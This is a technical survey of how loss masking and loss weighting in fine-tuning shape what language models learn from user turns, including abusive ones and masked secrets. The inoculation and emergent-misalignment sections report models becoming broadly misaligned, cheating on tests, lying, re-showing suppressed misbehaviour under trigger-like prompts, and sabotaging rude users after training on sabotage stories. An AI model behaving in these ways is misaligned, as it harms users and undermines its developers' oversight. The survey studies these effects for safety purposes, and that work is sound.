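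Developers may also train a model on replies that it wrote itself. Each reply still produces a gradient, because the model gave it a probability below one. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) notes in a derivation that these gradients cancel out on average. In the worked example, the model writes "Fixing" after "useless" 76.9% of the time and "Thanks" 23.1% of the time. The gradient on the output for "Fixing" is −0.231 in the first case and +0.769 in the second, so the weighted average is zero. The cancellation requires a fair sample of replies from the model's current weights. It fails if the developer keeps only the replies that users liked, and it becomes inexact as soon as training changes the weights. In tests on instruction following, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a model's own replies disturbed other tasks less than ordinary fine-tuning did, but more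 than reinforcement learning did.

Logs used to train a later model usually contain an earlier model's replies, so nothing ensures that the resulting weight updates cancel out. If the two models handle abuse in much the same way, training on the old conversations will change little. If the developer has since trained the new model to set limits with abusive users, training on logs of its predecessor apologising to them will make the new model more likely to apologise.

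## What changes when only the masked text is changed

In the worked example with one attention head, training on the same reply raised a weight when the reply followed "useless" and lowered it when the reply followed "wonderful". Researchers have made similar comparisons with full-sized language models by training copies of a model on the same replies, varying only the text before them, and then testing each copy without that text. The altered text is a set of rules, an instruction or a reason for a request, never an insult, but the results still give some idea of which unscored words have a lasting effect on a model.

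### Rules that the model reads but never predicts

The cleanest comparison uses an artificial translation task. Zhu and colleagues invented a chain of alphabets, each with eight or ten characters, and five phrasebooks for translating from one alphabet to the next. Each phrasebook has rules for replacing every pair of characters with another pair. To translate a string, the model has to shift the characters one place to the left, apply the first phrasebook, shift again, apply the second, and so on. With ten characters per alphabet, each phrasebook has 100 rules, for a total of 500. Each character of the answer depends on ten characters of the original, so the rules are very hard to work out from finished translations.

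Zhu and colleagues first taught Llama 3.2 3B to use phrasebooks in its context. Every example had new random phrasebooks, so the model had little chance to memorise any of them. They then fixed one set of phrasebooks and trained copies of the model to translate with it. For some copies, the context also contained rules from these phrasebooks. The loss excluded the rules and covered only the output, which consisted of filler tokens that give the model room to compute, followed by the translation.

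One training method hid a random 20% of the rules that each example needed. Another started with all the needed rules and some extra ones, then gradually hid them until none remained after 60% of training. Both methods produced models that could translate with no phrasebook in the context, and both needed about a tenth as many examples as training without any rules.

Three variations failed, some with results close to random guessing. In one, the context always held every rule the example needed. In another, the rules were wrong. The third skipped the preparatory stage, so the model had never learned to use a phrasebook. The variation with wrong rules is the strictest comparison because it changed only the content of the masked text. The questions, the answers and the schedule for hiding rules stayed the same, so the masked content determined whether the model learned the task.

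A model learns the rules only if some of them are missing from the context. When every rule it needs is there, it can look them all up and already predicts the answer well, which leaves little gradient to store the rules in the weights. Hiding a rule raises the loss on the characters that depend on it. In a simplified mathematical version of the task, Zhu and colleagues found that the gradient then points towards the missing rule, as long as most of the other rules are still there. When many are missing at once, it points towards the right rule less often.

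They also proved how much text this can save in the simplified version. With d phrasebooks and n characters per alphabet, the text needed to learn from finished translations alone can grow as $n^{\Omega(d)}$, which is exponential in the number of phrasebooks. A search procedure that hides one rule after another needs only $O(n^6 d \log d)$. For ordinary training by gradient descent, they have a proof for two phrasebooks and a conjecture for more.

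Zhu and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the context but that no training example required. The model saw these rules repeatedly, but it did no better than chance when it later had to translate strings that required them. Even for rules it had learned to apply, the model rarely produced the right-hand side as text when given the left-hand side. When the researchers restricted its choices to the correct alphabet, it succeeded at most 3.2% of the time, compared with 1% to 1.6% for guessing.

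*Pretraining with Masked Backstories in a Toy World* extends the idea to pretraining. It uses transformers with only millions of weights to predict series of numbers from simple dynamical systems. The masked text makes the scored numbers almost perfectly predictable. The models then memorised less about the particular systems in their training data and got better at working out a new system from its context. Useful text in the context can therefore keep information out of the weights.

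If an assistant answers "Fixing it now" whatever the user says, the model probably learns little from a masked insult, which resembles a rule that no example needs. If the assistant apologises instead, the model can use the insult to predict the apology, as long as the insult is in the context. But if packing texts into sequences cuts off the insult and keeps the apology, training pushes the model towards apologising unprompted. This extrapolates from a puzzle with exact rules to ordinary conversation, and Zhu and colleagues leave realistic tasks to future work.

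### Instructions that keep a habit from spreading

Tan and colleagues used unscored text for the opposite purpose, to stop a model from learning a habit shown in its training replies. In one experiment they fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school maths questions with Spanish replies in capital letters. The loss covered only the replies, which were of the same kind for every copy, but the system message before each question differed between copies. The table shows how the copies answered afterwards under a system message that none of them had seen in training, "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise."

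| System message during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 2% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 96% |

The copy with the plain message learned both habits. The others mostly learned only the habit that their system message did not mention, although no training reply showed one habit without the other. But the strength of the effect depends on the test message. When Tan and colleagues shortened it to "You are a helpful assistant.", the copy in the middle row answered in English capitals only 35% of the time.

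The method also works when the two habits occur in different replies. After fine-tuning on a mixture of Spanish and French answers, GPT-4.1 answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When Tan and colleagues added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half of the data and changed nothing else, the fine-tuned model reliably answered in French.

This technique is called inoculation prompting. The proposed explanation is that a system message asking for Spanish makes the Spanish in the answers less surprising to the model, so the capitals supply most of the training signal. The model's probabilities during training fit this account. When the training system message asked for Spanish, answers in English capitals quickly became very likely under a neutral message, while the probability of ordinary Spanish answers soon levelled off.

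On this account, the effect of a masked sentence should depend on what the model already associates with it. Tan and colleagues tested this by first training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in German when the system message was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then trained it on German replies alone. When these replies came with "You are a helpful assistant.", the model afterwards spoke German even as Bob, but when they came with "You are Alice.", it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage of training, "You are Alice." did not stop the German from spreading. The German replies and the masked sentence were the same with and without that stage, so the difference came from what the model had learned beforehand. Surprise may not be the whole explanation, though, since a similar test that paired Alice with capital letters had a weaker effect.

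A second paper from the same month, *Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tests the method in four settings. In one, some training examples contain code that passes the given test cases but fails on other inputs. When the researchers changed the prompts to ask for that kind of code, the models learned less of the habit without losing much of the skill they were meant to learn. Prompts that drew out the bad behaviour more strongly before training also protected better against it, as the explanation from surprise would predict.

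One of Tan and colleagues' results fits less well. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write lists of random numbers, and fine-tuned another copy on the lists. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Adding an instruction to love owls to the training data prevented the change, and so did an instruction to hate owls, but an instruction to love birds did not. Mentioning owls seems to have mattered more than the attitude expressed towards them, which suggests that "useless" in a masked turn could have effects that don't depend on the insult's meaning.

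### The same insecure code for a different reason

Inoculation is best known as a remedy for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly more broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models also became more likely to express anti-human views when answering questions unrelated to code. In a control, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate educational purpose. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned.

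This control is closer to the case of hostile turns than a system message is, because the change is in the user's request. Tan and colleagues found that these models wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the educational reason. The reason did affect how far the bad behaviour spread to other topics.

A fixed system message can have the same effect. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training sets that cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1. One contained insecure code, another contained cheating on tests, and the third contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. After training, they removed the message, asked each model eight open-ended questions 100 times each, and had another model judge the answers. Misaligned answers became much rarer in all three cases, and the models kept the narrow behaviour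 from their training. They repeated the result with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

The effect depended on the message's wording. A message that described the subtle errors in the code worked about as well as the one about malice. Neither a meaningless string nor a placebo of similar length and style that mentioned writing code but no errors worked. "You are malicious" nearly eliminated the misaligned answers, but "You are evil" had a clearly weaker effect, for no obvious reason.

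We can be less sure that the loss excluded the altered text in all these experiments. Tan and colleagues confirm that it did in their language and capital-letter tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but they trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where OpenAI's software determines which tokens count toward the loss. If that software did score the system message, the comparison would probably still be valid, because a message identical in every example soon becomes almost perfectly predictable and then produces little gradient. This argument doesn't apply to the educational requests, which vary from one example to the next.

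### When the habit comes back

A model that doesn't show a habit in ordinary use may still have learned it. Tan and colleagues brought emergent misalignment back with system messages that only mentioned code security. The system message "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" made models from the educational control misbehave a small fraction of the time, but had no such effect on the original model.

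Dubiński and colleagues' *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same weakness in GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the message about malice. The models looked much better on standard tests but gave misaligned answers under various harmless system messages. Training a model on a bad reply in a particular context seems to tie the reply to that context and to others like it.

It is still unclear how similar a context must be to the original inoculation prompt to bring back the suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal state just before it replies to a test prompt with its state after the original inoculation prompt. The more similar the two states were, the more strongly the behaviour returned, and this similarity predicted the return better than similarity in wording did. A prompt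 could therefore trigger the behaviour without sharing any obvious words with the training text.

Not every inoculated model has this problem to a serious degree. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, in which Qwen3-32B learns to tell obvious lies. The inoculated model gave 3 misaligned answers out of 721, or 0.42%. The original experiment also found little misalignment under harmless messages for this model and dataset. But the repetition used one training run and eight questions, too few to rule out misalignment triggered by other prompts.

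*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied the method during midtraining and used an invented token to mark the bad examples. Every system message that contained the token raised misalignment. Negated versions of the message, and versions that replaced the token with English synonyms, often did too, though the results varied widely between training runs. This is weaker evidence about masked text because midtraining usually computes the loss on every token, but it suggests that a model may react to a cue even when the surrounding sentence negates it.

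*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes a repair that again changes only the context. The researchers collect the inoculated model's own replies to prompts without the inoculation message, then prepend the message to the same prompts and train the model to give the same replies. This is meant to stop the message from working as a trigger. A developer could similarly train the model to answer an insulting request as it would a polite one.

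### Replies with no user turn at all

A more drastic change is to delete the user's message. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned some pretrained models on 1,030 replies with nothing in the user's turn, and others on the same replies with the matching instructions. The loss covered only the reply in both cases. An automated judge then compared the two kinds of model on new instructions.

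Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on replies alone won 43.3% of these comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. The pretrained model without fine-tuning won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. So training on replies alone produced most of the gain from ordinary SFT.

OLMo-7B still had a win rate of 43.3% after Hewitt and colleagues removed most of the places where replies restated the question. This restating could have explained part of the result, because it would let a model reconstruct the missing instruction. They estimated that slightly under 10% of the replies began this way.

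Pretraining may already teach models which replies belong to which instructions. Researchers tested this by giving models an instruction and comparing the probability of its real reply with that of a good reply to a different instruction. Pretrained Llama-2-7B preferred the real reply 80.4% of the time, and the version with ordinary SFT did so 77.4% of the time. The pretrained model could usually match replies to instructions, but it gave even higher probability to text that was not a helpful reply, such as a continuation of the user's request. Training on replies makes replies in general more likely, and the model can then produce one that fits the instruction.

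*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) reports a similar result with four newer models and three sets of replies, also with the loss on replies only. Human raters found 84% of Gemma-2-2B's answers and 90% of Gemma-2-9B's acceptable. But on a test that breaks requests into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of them after training on replies without the instructions, compared with 77% after ordinary SFT. The version trained on replies alone tended to miss details of format, such as where to put a list of keywords.

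The experiment on refusals is more relevant to abuse. An and colleagues mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary replies. The refusals explained the safety rule behind them, but the training data didn't contain the dangerous requests that had prompted them. The models still learned to refuse dangerous requests nearly as often as models that had seen the requests, and they did not refuse harmless ones much more often. If the same holds for abuse, deleting insults from a log would not prevent a model from learning how the assistant responded to them, because a reply such as "I'm happy to help, but please stop insulting me" contains enough information for the model to learn when to use it.

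These studies suggest that much of what SFT teaches is the general distribution of replies. The later work on inoculation limits that conclusion, because there a single masked sentence determined how widely a habit spread. The two findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of replies. A pretrained model can already match the helpful replies in response tuning to the right instructions. Insecure code and unprompted Spanish are unlikely after an ordinary request, so how widely they spread can depend on whether the context explains them.

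Training a model on one kind of reply also spreads that style to other replies less than one might expect, if the context makes clear what prompted it. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B only on poems that followed requests for poems. The fine-tuned model won 22.9% of comparisons on general instructions, far more than the model before fine-tuning, and it wrote in verse mainly when the instruction resembled those in its training.

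### The missing experiment with hostile turns

The direct test would train two copies of a model on the same replies, with the loss covering only those replies. The replies would follow hostile user turns in one copy's training data and neutral turns with the same requests in the other's. Researchers would then compare how the copies answer polite, irritated and abusive users. No preprint seems to report such an experiment.

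The nearest work, *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), keeps the hostile conversation fixed and changes the model. The researchers gave a base model and several fine-tuned versions the same conversation histories, in which a user rejects the assistant seven times. They measured frustration with a probe, a tool that estimates a property from a model's internal numbers. Rejection raised the base model's reading by 1.2 standard deviations compared with neutral histories. All the fine-tuned versions had lower readings than the base model on the rejection histories and misbehaved less. One version's misbehaviour fell by 16.3 percentage points after rejection, but by about two points more after neutral histories, so fine-tuning had mostly made it better behaved in general rather than more tolerant of rejection.

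*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that training can produce a harmful reaction to rudeness. After fine-tuning on 6,000 stories, 2,000 of them about sabotage, GPT-4.1 recommended an unsafe option to rude users in all four test scenarios, at rates between 8.4% and 64.4%. The original model almost never did so, and neither did versions trained on 100 sabotage stories or none. The insults were unrelated to the requests, and the users had also offered a safe option. However, the researchers changed the stories that the model trained on, so the result doesn't show what a masked insult would do.

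The inoculation experiments suggest what the missing test would find. Suppose the logs contain grovelling apologies. An apology is not very surprising after an insult, so a model trained with both should learn to grovel mainly to hostile users. The same apology is harder to explain after a neutral request, and training on it there should make the model more inclined to grovel to everyone. If so, a developer who deletes the insults but keeps the replies could make the problem worse. Removing the whole exchange or rewriting the reply would be safer.

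The work on triggers suggests that the model could still give such apologies to users who are merely disappointed, because their messages may put it in an internal state similar to the one abusive messages produce. Nobody has measured how similar the two states are.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect than in the inoculation experiments. An inoculation prompt describes the unwanted behaviour directly and usually appears in every relevant example, whereas insults vary, make up a small share of ordinary logs, and rarely tell the assistant how to behave. An insult that doesn't help to predict the reply may have no more effect than Tan and colleagues' placebo.

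The result of a direct test could depend largely on which replies it uses. "Fixing it now" fits an insult and a polite request about equally well, so the two copies would probably end up much the same. An apology for being useless fits only the insult, so the copies should differ most when trained on replies like that. A useful experiment would include both kinds of reply, along with a third copy trained on the replies after irrelevant text of the same length. The third copy is needed to separate the effect of hostility from the effect of having different words in the context.

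## Whether masked words can be recovered from the model

A hostile turn could change how a later model replies without leaving any of its wording in the weights. Researchers have more closely studied the narrower question of whether the wording itself survives, because organisations that fine-tune models on medical letters, emails or customer requests need to know whether outsiders could extract the text.

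### The same signature with and without a mask

In *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, Kosireddy and Lucas (2025) ran the simplest test of whether masked words can be recovered from a model. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 model with 125 million weights, on emails from the energy company Enron. In 100 of the emails, they replaced the sign-off with the address and phone number of an invented person, Blizzard T. Husky. They trained one copy of the model on every token and another with the signature left out of the loss.

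They then gave each copy the start of the signature, up to the name, and sampled 100 continuations. The copy trained on every token completed the signature every time, and the masked copy never did. When the prompt was a single space, the unmasked copy produced the full signature in 47% of samples, and the masked copy never did.

Zero out of 100 doesn't rule out occasional leaks, since a model that revealed the signature 3% of the time would still pass such a test about once in twenty tries. The signature was also easy to protect by masking. It comes at the end of an email, usually with little scored text after it, so it could barely affect the weights once masked. A user's message in SFT can still affect them through the scored reply that follows.

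### Requests that the loss does cover

In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned larger models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 requests and answers. They used no mask, so the loss covered the requests too, and they recovered up to 76.3% of the requests word for word.

That figure comes from an unusual situation in which the supplier of the original model had secretly prepared it to reveal the data a customer later trained it on. In one comparison using Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues recovered 39.6% of the requests from a prepared model and less than 10% from an unprepared one.

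Zhang and colleagues attribute the leak to the loss on the requests, which they say makes the model memorise them. In their view, the supplier's preparation only gives an outsider a way to extract them. They also found that longer fine-tuning can make more of the requests recoverable, which fits this explanation. But their main experiments didn't include a run with the requests masked, so they don't show how much of the leak a mask would have prevented. Kosireddy and Lucas made that comparison, but with one signature in a far smaller model.

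### Planted codes

Counting complete recoveries misses fainter memories. Researchers therefore plant canaries, which are made-up secrets such as random codes, and check how highly the trained model ranks the true secret among all the possible ones. If there are N candidates and the true secret has rank r, its exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

There are 10,000 four-digit codes, so a code the model ranks first has the maximum exposure, 13.29. A code ranked 100th has an exposure of 6.64. A code the model has learned nothing about will typically rank near 5,000th, for an exposure of about 1. Exposure depends only on rank, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the model will write the code when prompted.

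Schwarzschild and colleagues, at OpenAI, used canaries to test how the masked part of a conversation affects what a model memorises from the scored part. In their simplest experiment, the user's message is a rough draft of an email with the sender's name, address and four-digit code, and the assistant's reply is a polished version with the same details. The loss covers only the reply, which always contains the code. The user's message shows the code in some versions, encodes it in others and replaces it with "[redacted]" in the rest.

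Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, trained on ordinary emails mixed with 64 such canaries. Each model was then asked for every code with the user's copy hidden. After 64 repetitions of each canary, every model trained on redacted messages recovered all 64 codes. Models that had seen the codes in the user's messages recovered none, and their exposure stayed near the level of guessing.

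The models trained on visible codes had learned to copy. When the researchers put a new code in the message, Qwen3-1.7B always wrote the new one.

The contrast also held when fine-tuning taught the model a useful task. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. The median exposure was below 1.2 after 64 repetitions of the visible codes, but it reached the maximum within 16 repetitions of the redacted codes. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images and text, on screenshots containing longer codes. Its median exposure was 1.39 after 128 repetitions of the visible codes, but it reached the maximum after four repetitions of the redacted codes.

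### Why a visible code leaves so little behind

Training does little to make a model memorize a code it can copy from the context, because predictable tokens produce only a small gradient. If a four-digit code isn't in the context and the model gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.1, the total loss is 4 × 2.303, or 9.21, and each correct digit gets an upward push of 0.9. The model can reduce this loss only by connecting the digits with something else in the context, such as the sender's name. If the code is in the context and the model copies each digit with a probability of 0.99, the total loss is 0.04 and the push on each digit is 0.01, so remembering whose code it was would reduce the loss very little.

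In the encoded messages, Schwarzschild and colleagues either wrote the code as a string of 14 binary digits or turned it into a series of fruit names by a rule that the model had to learn. Both versions determine the code completely, but the model can't copy it directly. At higher repetition counts, exposure was generally lower than for visible codes and higher than for redacted ones, but no model trained on encoded messages recovered a code after 64 repetitions when the encoded version was missing from the prompt.

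Those models had nevertheless stored a good deal. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B recovered all 64 codes when given the encoded messages from training. Given 256 new codes in the same encodings, they recovered none in the binary encoding and only four or five in the fruit encoding. They often got the first digit of a new code right, so they had learned part of the rule, but they must have relied heavily on remembering particular pairings to recover the familiar codes.

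The stored answers were tied mainly to the encoded text rather than to the sender. When the researchers paired one sender's encoded text with another sender, the models usually gave the answer that went with the text. A model can therefore hold information that appears only when part of the original masked text is back in its context, and a recovery test that omits that text will miss it.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, found a similar pattern in smaller models, but with a limit. They invented files on job applicants and trained Pythia models to extract each applicant's email address, phone number and postal address. The file was in the masked prompt, and the loss covered only the extracted details. To test what the models had memorized, they removed the file from the prompt and left the applicant's name and application number.

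The models showed little sign of memorising the details until the loss on held-out examples stopped improving, which is when a careful developer would stop training. Memorisation then rose until the models had trained for roughly ten times as long. Being able to copy a detail from the context therefore only delays memorisation, because a model that copies almost perfectly can still lower its loss a little by fitting individual examples. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mostly measured whether a model's scores can be used to tell details it trained on from unfamiliar ones, which is a weaker standard than recovering the details.

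They also replaced the contact details with a number that the model had to calculate from six facts in the file, using a rule that the text never stated. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and memorised almost none of the numbers. When the rule was too hard, they associated the numbers with the applicants' names instead. This resembles the result with the redacted codes, although here the masked file contained everything needed to calculate the number. The outcome depends on whether the model can use the masked text to predict the reply.

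In all these experiments, the secret was in the scored reply, and none of Schwarzschild and colleagues' canaries had a code that appeared only in the user's message. Such a code would probably leave even less trace because the model would never have to write it, but this is an inference. The closest evidence is from Zhu and colleagues' phrasebooks, where models learned to apply the masked rules but could hardly ever recite them.

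### Names that appear only in the input

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) looked at secrets that appear only in the input. Its main dataset was 26,306 discharge letters from a German hospital. The models had to read a letter and write the plan for follow-up care. The letters contained people's names, but the researchers had replaced any names in the plans with placeholders.

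To test for memory, they gave each model the 50 tokens before a name in a letter. In a stronger version of the test, they also gave it the name's initial. They counted how often the model continued with the right name and how often it produced any name in the dataset. These are the results of the stronger version.

| Model | Right name: before → after fine-tuning | Any name in the dataset: before → after |
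|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 → 91 | 9,638 → 11,754 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 → 57 | 9,112 → 13,920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 → 48 | 8,379 → 7,564 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 → 21 | 4,885 → 7,143 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 → 24 | 2,338 → 5,925 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 → 70 | 8,934 → 6,292 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 → 47 | 10,633 → 11,650 |

Correct names became more common in four models and less common in three. The larger counts for any name are hard to interpret as memorization, since models that had never trained on the private letters already produced thousands of matching names, presumably because many of the names are common.

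Chance differences between training runs also matter. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B five times with different random seeds. Names of any kind appeared 9,835 times on average, close to the 9,638 times before fine-tuning. Correct names appeared more often in all five runs, 46 times on average compared with 25 before. But they included an average of 14 different names, compared with 15 before, so fine-tuning seems to have made the model repeat certain names more often rather than produce a wider range of them.

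A name's frequency in the letters only weakly predicted how often the model produced it. In a straight-line fit for Llama 3.2 1B, frequency accounted for less than a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.237). Names in the letters' headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than repetition. That would fit the canary results, but they didn't test it directly.

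It is also unclear whether this is evidence about masked text, because the paper says that the names are absent from the training targets but not whether the loss excluded the letters. Its appendix mentions only Hugging Face's SFTTrainer, whose default masking depends on the data format. The "masked" names in the follow-up plans are placeholders in the text, which is different from loss masking.

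If the loss excluded the letters, the study shows at most a small and inconsistent leak from masked text. If the loss included them, the models were trained directly on the names, yet few of the right ones were recovered. In that case the study provides little evidence about masking, but it does show that even scored text isn't always easy to recover.

### What could survive of an insult

A model seems unlikely to memorize a masked insult word for word, especially if the reply would suit any request, as "Fixing it now" does. Memorization is more likely if the loss covers the insult and the same wording occurs many times, for example because users paste a message they found online.

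The number of repetitions needed for this varies. In one of Schwarzschild and colleagues' comparisons, moving eight repetitions of each redacted code from the start of training to the end raised the median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. In another, adding more frequently repeated canaries raised the median exposure of codes that appeared only once from 4.11 to 6.99. A scored insult might similarly be easier to recover if the training set contains many others in the same format, though nobody seems to have tested this with ordinary messages.

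A reply sometimes quotes the user, as in "I'm sorry I've been useless". If a developer deletes the user's insult but keeps the apology, the model can no longer copy "useless" and has to predict it from the rest of the conversation, as it had to predict the redacted codes. "Useless" is much easier to guess than a random code, so the effect would be smaller, but an unusual insult quoted in full could end up in the weights.

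Most insults are also too common to trace to one conversation. A model that continues "You useless" with "thing" may have learned the phrase from novels or web forums rather than from a masked conversation. To separate these possibilities, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split the training data in half, train a model on each half, and subtract one model's log-probability for a token from the other's.

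Suppose the model trained on the half with the insult gives "thing" a probability of 0.12, and the other model gives it 0.10. The difference in log-probability, 0.18, would be slight evidence of a memory specific to that half of the data. If thousands of users type the same insult, it will occur in both halves and the difference will mostly disappear, even if both models have become more likely to write it. A model can therefore learn to be abusive without a privacy test detecting memory of any user's message.

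These studies also do not measure changes in a model's disposition, meaning how it tends to treat users. A second experiment by Kosireddy and Lucas shows how much recall and behaviour can differ. They inserted the same three common words, in an odd order, into 100 emails and ended each email with a sentence saying that someone had modified it. In one version of the training, the mask covered the three words but not the final sentence.

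The model trained with this mask never produced the three words in 100 samples from a blank prompt, while the unmasked version produced them in 6% of samples. But when a prompt contained the three words, the masked version added the final sentence 89% of the time, and the unmasked version did so 75% of the time. The masked model had learned to react to a phrase that it never wrote. A later model could learn to react to a particular insult in the same way, even if nobody can recover the insult from it.

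## Fine-tuning with loss on the user's words

Leaving the user's turns in the loss trains the model to write user messages such as "You useless thing" as well as to answer them. A developer can weaken this effect by giving the user's tokens a small weight, a compromise that Raschka describes.

### A weight instead of a mask

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, use one weight for each speaker. If U stands for the positions of the user's tokens and A for those of the assistant's, their loss is

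$$L = -\frac{\lambda_U \sum_{t \in U} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda_A \sum_{t \in A} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{N}$$

The weights λ_U and λ_A lie between 0 and 1, and N is the number of tokens whose weight isn't zero. Setting λ_U to 0 and λ_A to 1 gives the usual masked loss, while setting both to 1 gives full-sequence loss.

In the invented exchange, the three tokens of the insult had a total penalty of 9.904, and the four reply tokens had 2.408. With λ_U at 0.2 and λ_A at 1, the loss is (0.2 × 9.904 + 2.408) / 7, or 0.627. The insult accounts for 45% of the loss, compared with 80% at full weight. Its share of the gradients on the correct tokens' scores falls from 65% to 27%.

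N counts every token with a nonzero weight equally, so raising λ_U from zero to even 0.01 increases N from 4 to 7. Because the loss is divided by N, this reduces each reply token's contribution to the gradient by 43%, although the insult itself still contributes very little.

### Effects on task performance

In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) were among the first to argue systematically for computing loss on users' requests. Huerta-Enochian and Ko had also tried giving requests a small weight and found that this helped only when the replies were short. Shi and colleagues gave requests and replies full weight and left only the template's markers out of the loss. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on seven datasets of 1,030 to 13,533 examples, once with this loss and once with the usual mask.

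The benefit depended heavily on the training data. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges whether an answer beats a reference answer, computing loss on the requests raised the win rate from 4.42% to 9.78% for one dataset and from 5.12% to 10.10% for another. For LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen examples, the win rate stayed at about 33%. The method helped most when requests were long and replies short, or when there were few training examples.

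Shi and colleagues attribute this to reduced overfitting, meaning that the model fits its training replies less closely but predicts new ones better. After training on LIMA, the model trained on both requests and replies had a higher loss on the training replies than the model trained on replies alone (1.45 against 1.37), but a lower loss on replies from a different dataset (1.17 against 1.32). They recommend the method for particular cases, not as a replacement for masking.

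Chatterjee and colleagues tested the settings in between. They fine-tuned five models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three datasets, using 35 combinations of λ_U and λ_A for each pairing of model and dataset, or 525 trained models in total. The usual masked loss never had the best average score, and full-sequence loss had it in only one of the 15 pairings. The best models mostly combined a low-to-moderate weight on the user's tokens with a moderate-to-high weight on the assistant's. The best combination scored on average 6.55% higher, in relative terms, than the usual masked loss.

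That average overstates the benefit because it compares the best of 35 settings, picked after the tests, with one fixed setting. Chance alone would produce some gain. In nine of the 15 pairings, the gain was under 5%. A fairer figure is 2.44%. Chatterjee and colleagues measured this gain over the usual loss after further training on pairs of better and worse replies, using the settings that had done best before that stage.

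The evidence for a particular range of weights is also weaker than it looks. The best λ_U was 0.6 or lower in 61 of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and test, but about two thirds of the settings had a weight in that range, so random picks would have given around 49. The best λ_U was exactly zero in 32 of the 75, compared with about 11 for random picks. When λ_U is zero, the loss is the usual masked loss or a constant multiple of it. Multiplying the loss by a constant acts like changing the step size in plain gradient descent, and has even less effect with the common optimisers that rescale their own steps.

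The two studies' results conflict on when scoring requests helps. Shi and colleagues found the largest gains with long requests and short replies, while Chatterjee and colleagues found that the best λ_U tended to be higher when replies were long relative to requests. The second finding comes from only three datasets, too few to establish a trend.

A third comparison comes from Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. Masking the user's turns improved most test scores by only a few points. It helped most on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify. Hugging Face suggests that a model trained with the mask is less likely to restate the prompt and follows its constraints more closely.

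IFEval is also the test where Chatterjee and colleagues' models benefited from the highest average weight on the user's tokens, 0.48. Both results can be true, because Hugging Face compared zero weight with full weight, and a moderate weight could be better than either. The difference could also come from the data. In SmolLM3's baseline fine-tuning mixture, examples averaged 266 tokens of context and 2,150 tokens of reply, so the user's words made up a small part of the loss even without a mask.

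None of these researchers measured how a model's attitude to users changes when it learns to write users' messages. Chatterjee and colleagues tested whether models responded consistently when a request was misspelled, reworded or reformatted. Lower loss weights on the reply made the models more consistent, but the variations were not meant to be rude. Shi and colleagues included a group of tests on truthfulness, hate speech and ethics. Computing loss on the requests raised the average score for this group with four datasets and lowered it with three. Shi and colleagues warn that training on toxic instructions may lead to undesirable outputs, but they didn't test this with a toxic dataset.

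### The argument for masking, and an anecdote

The usual argument for masking is that an assistant doesn't have to write users' requests, whatever the effect on test scores. One alignment researcher supports it with a story about a friend who, in 2021, trained a customer-service model without masking users' messages. While the friend was demonstrating it to a potential customer, the model made an extremely inappropriate sexual comment. He eventually worked out that a user had once said this to the model.

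In the story, a user's mistreatment of one system reappears in a later model's own replies, which is the effect that worries people. But the story is a second-hand anecdote with no details of the model, the data or the chat template. Nobody can tell from it whether the model had learned to make such remarks as the assistant or had written a user's turn by mistake because of faulty markers.

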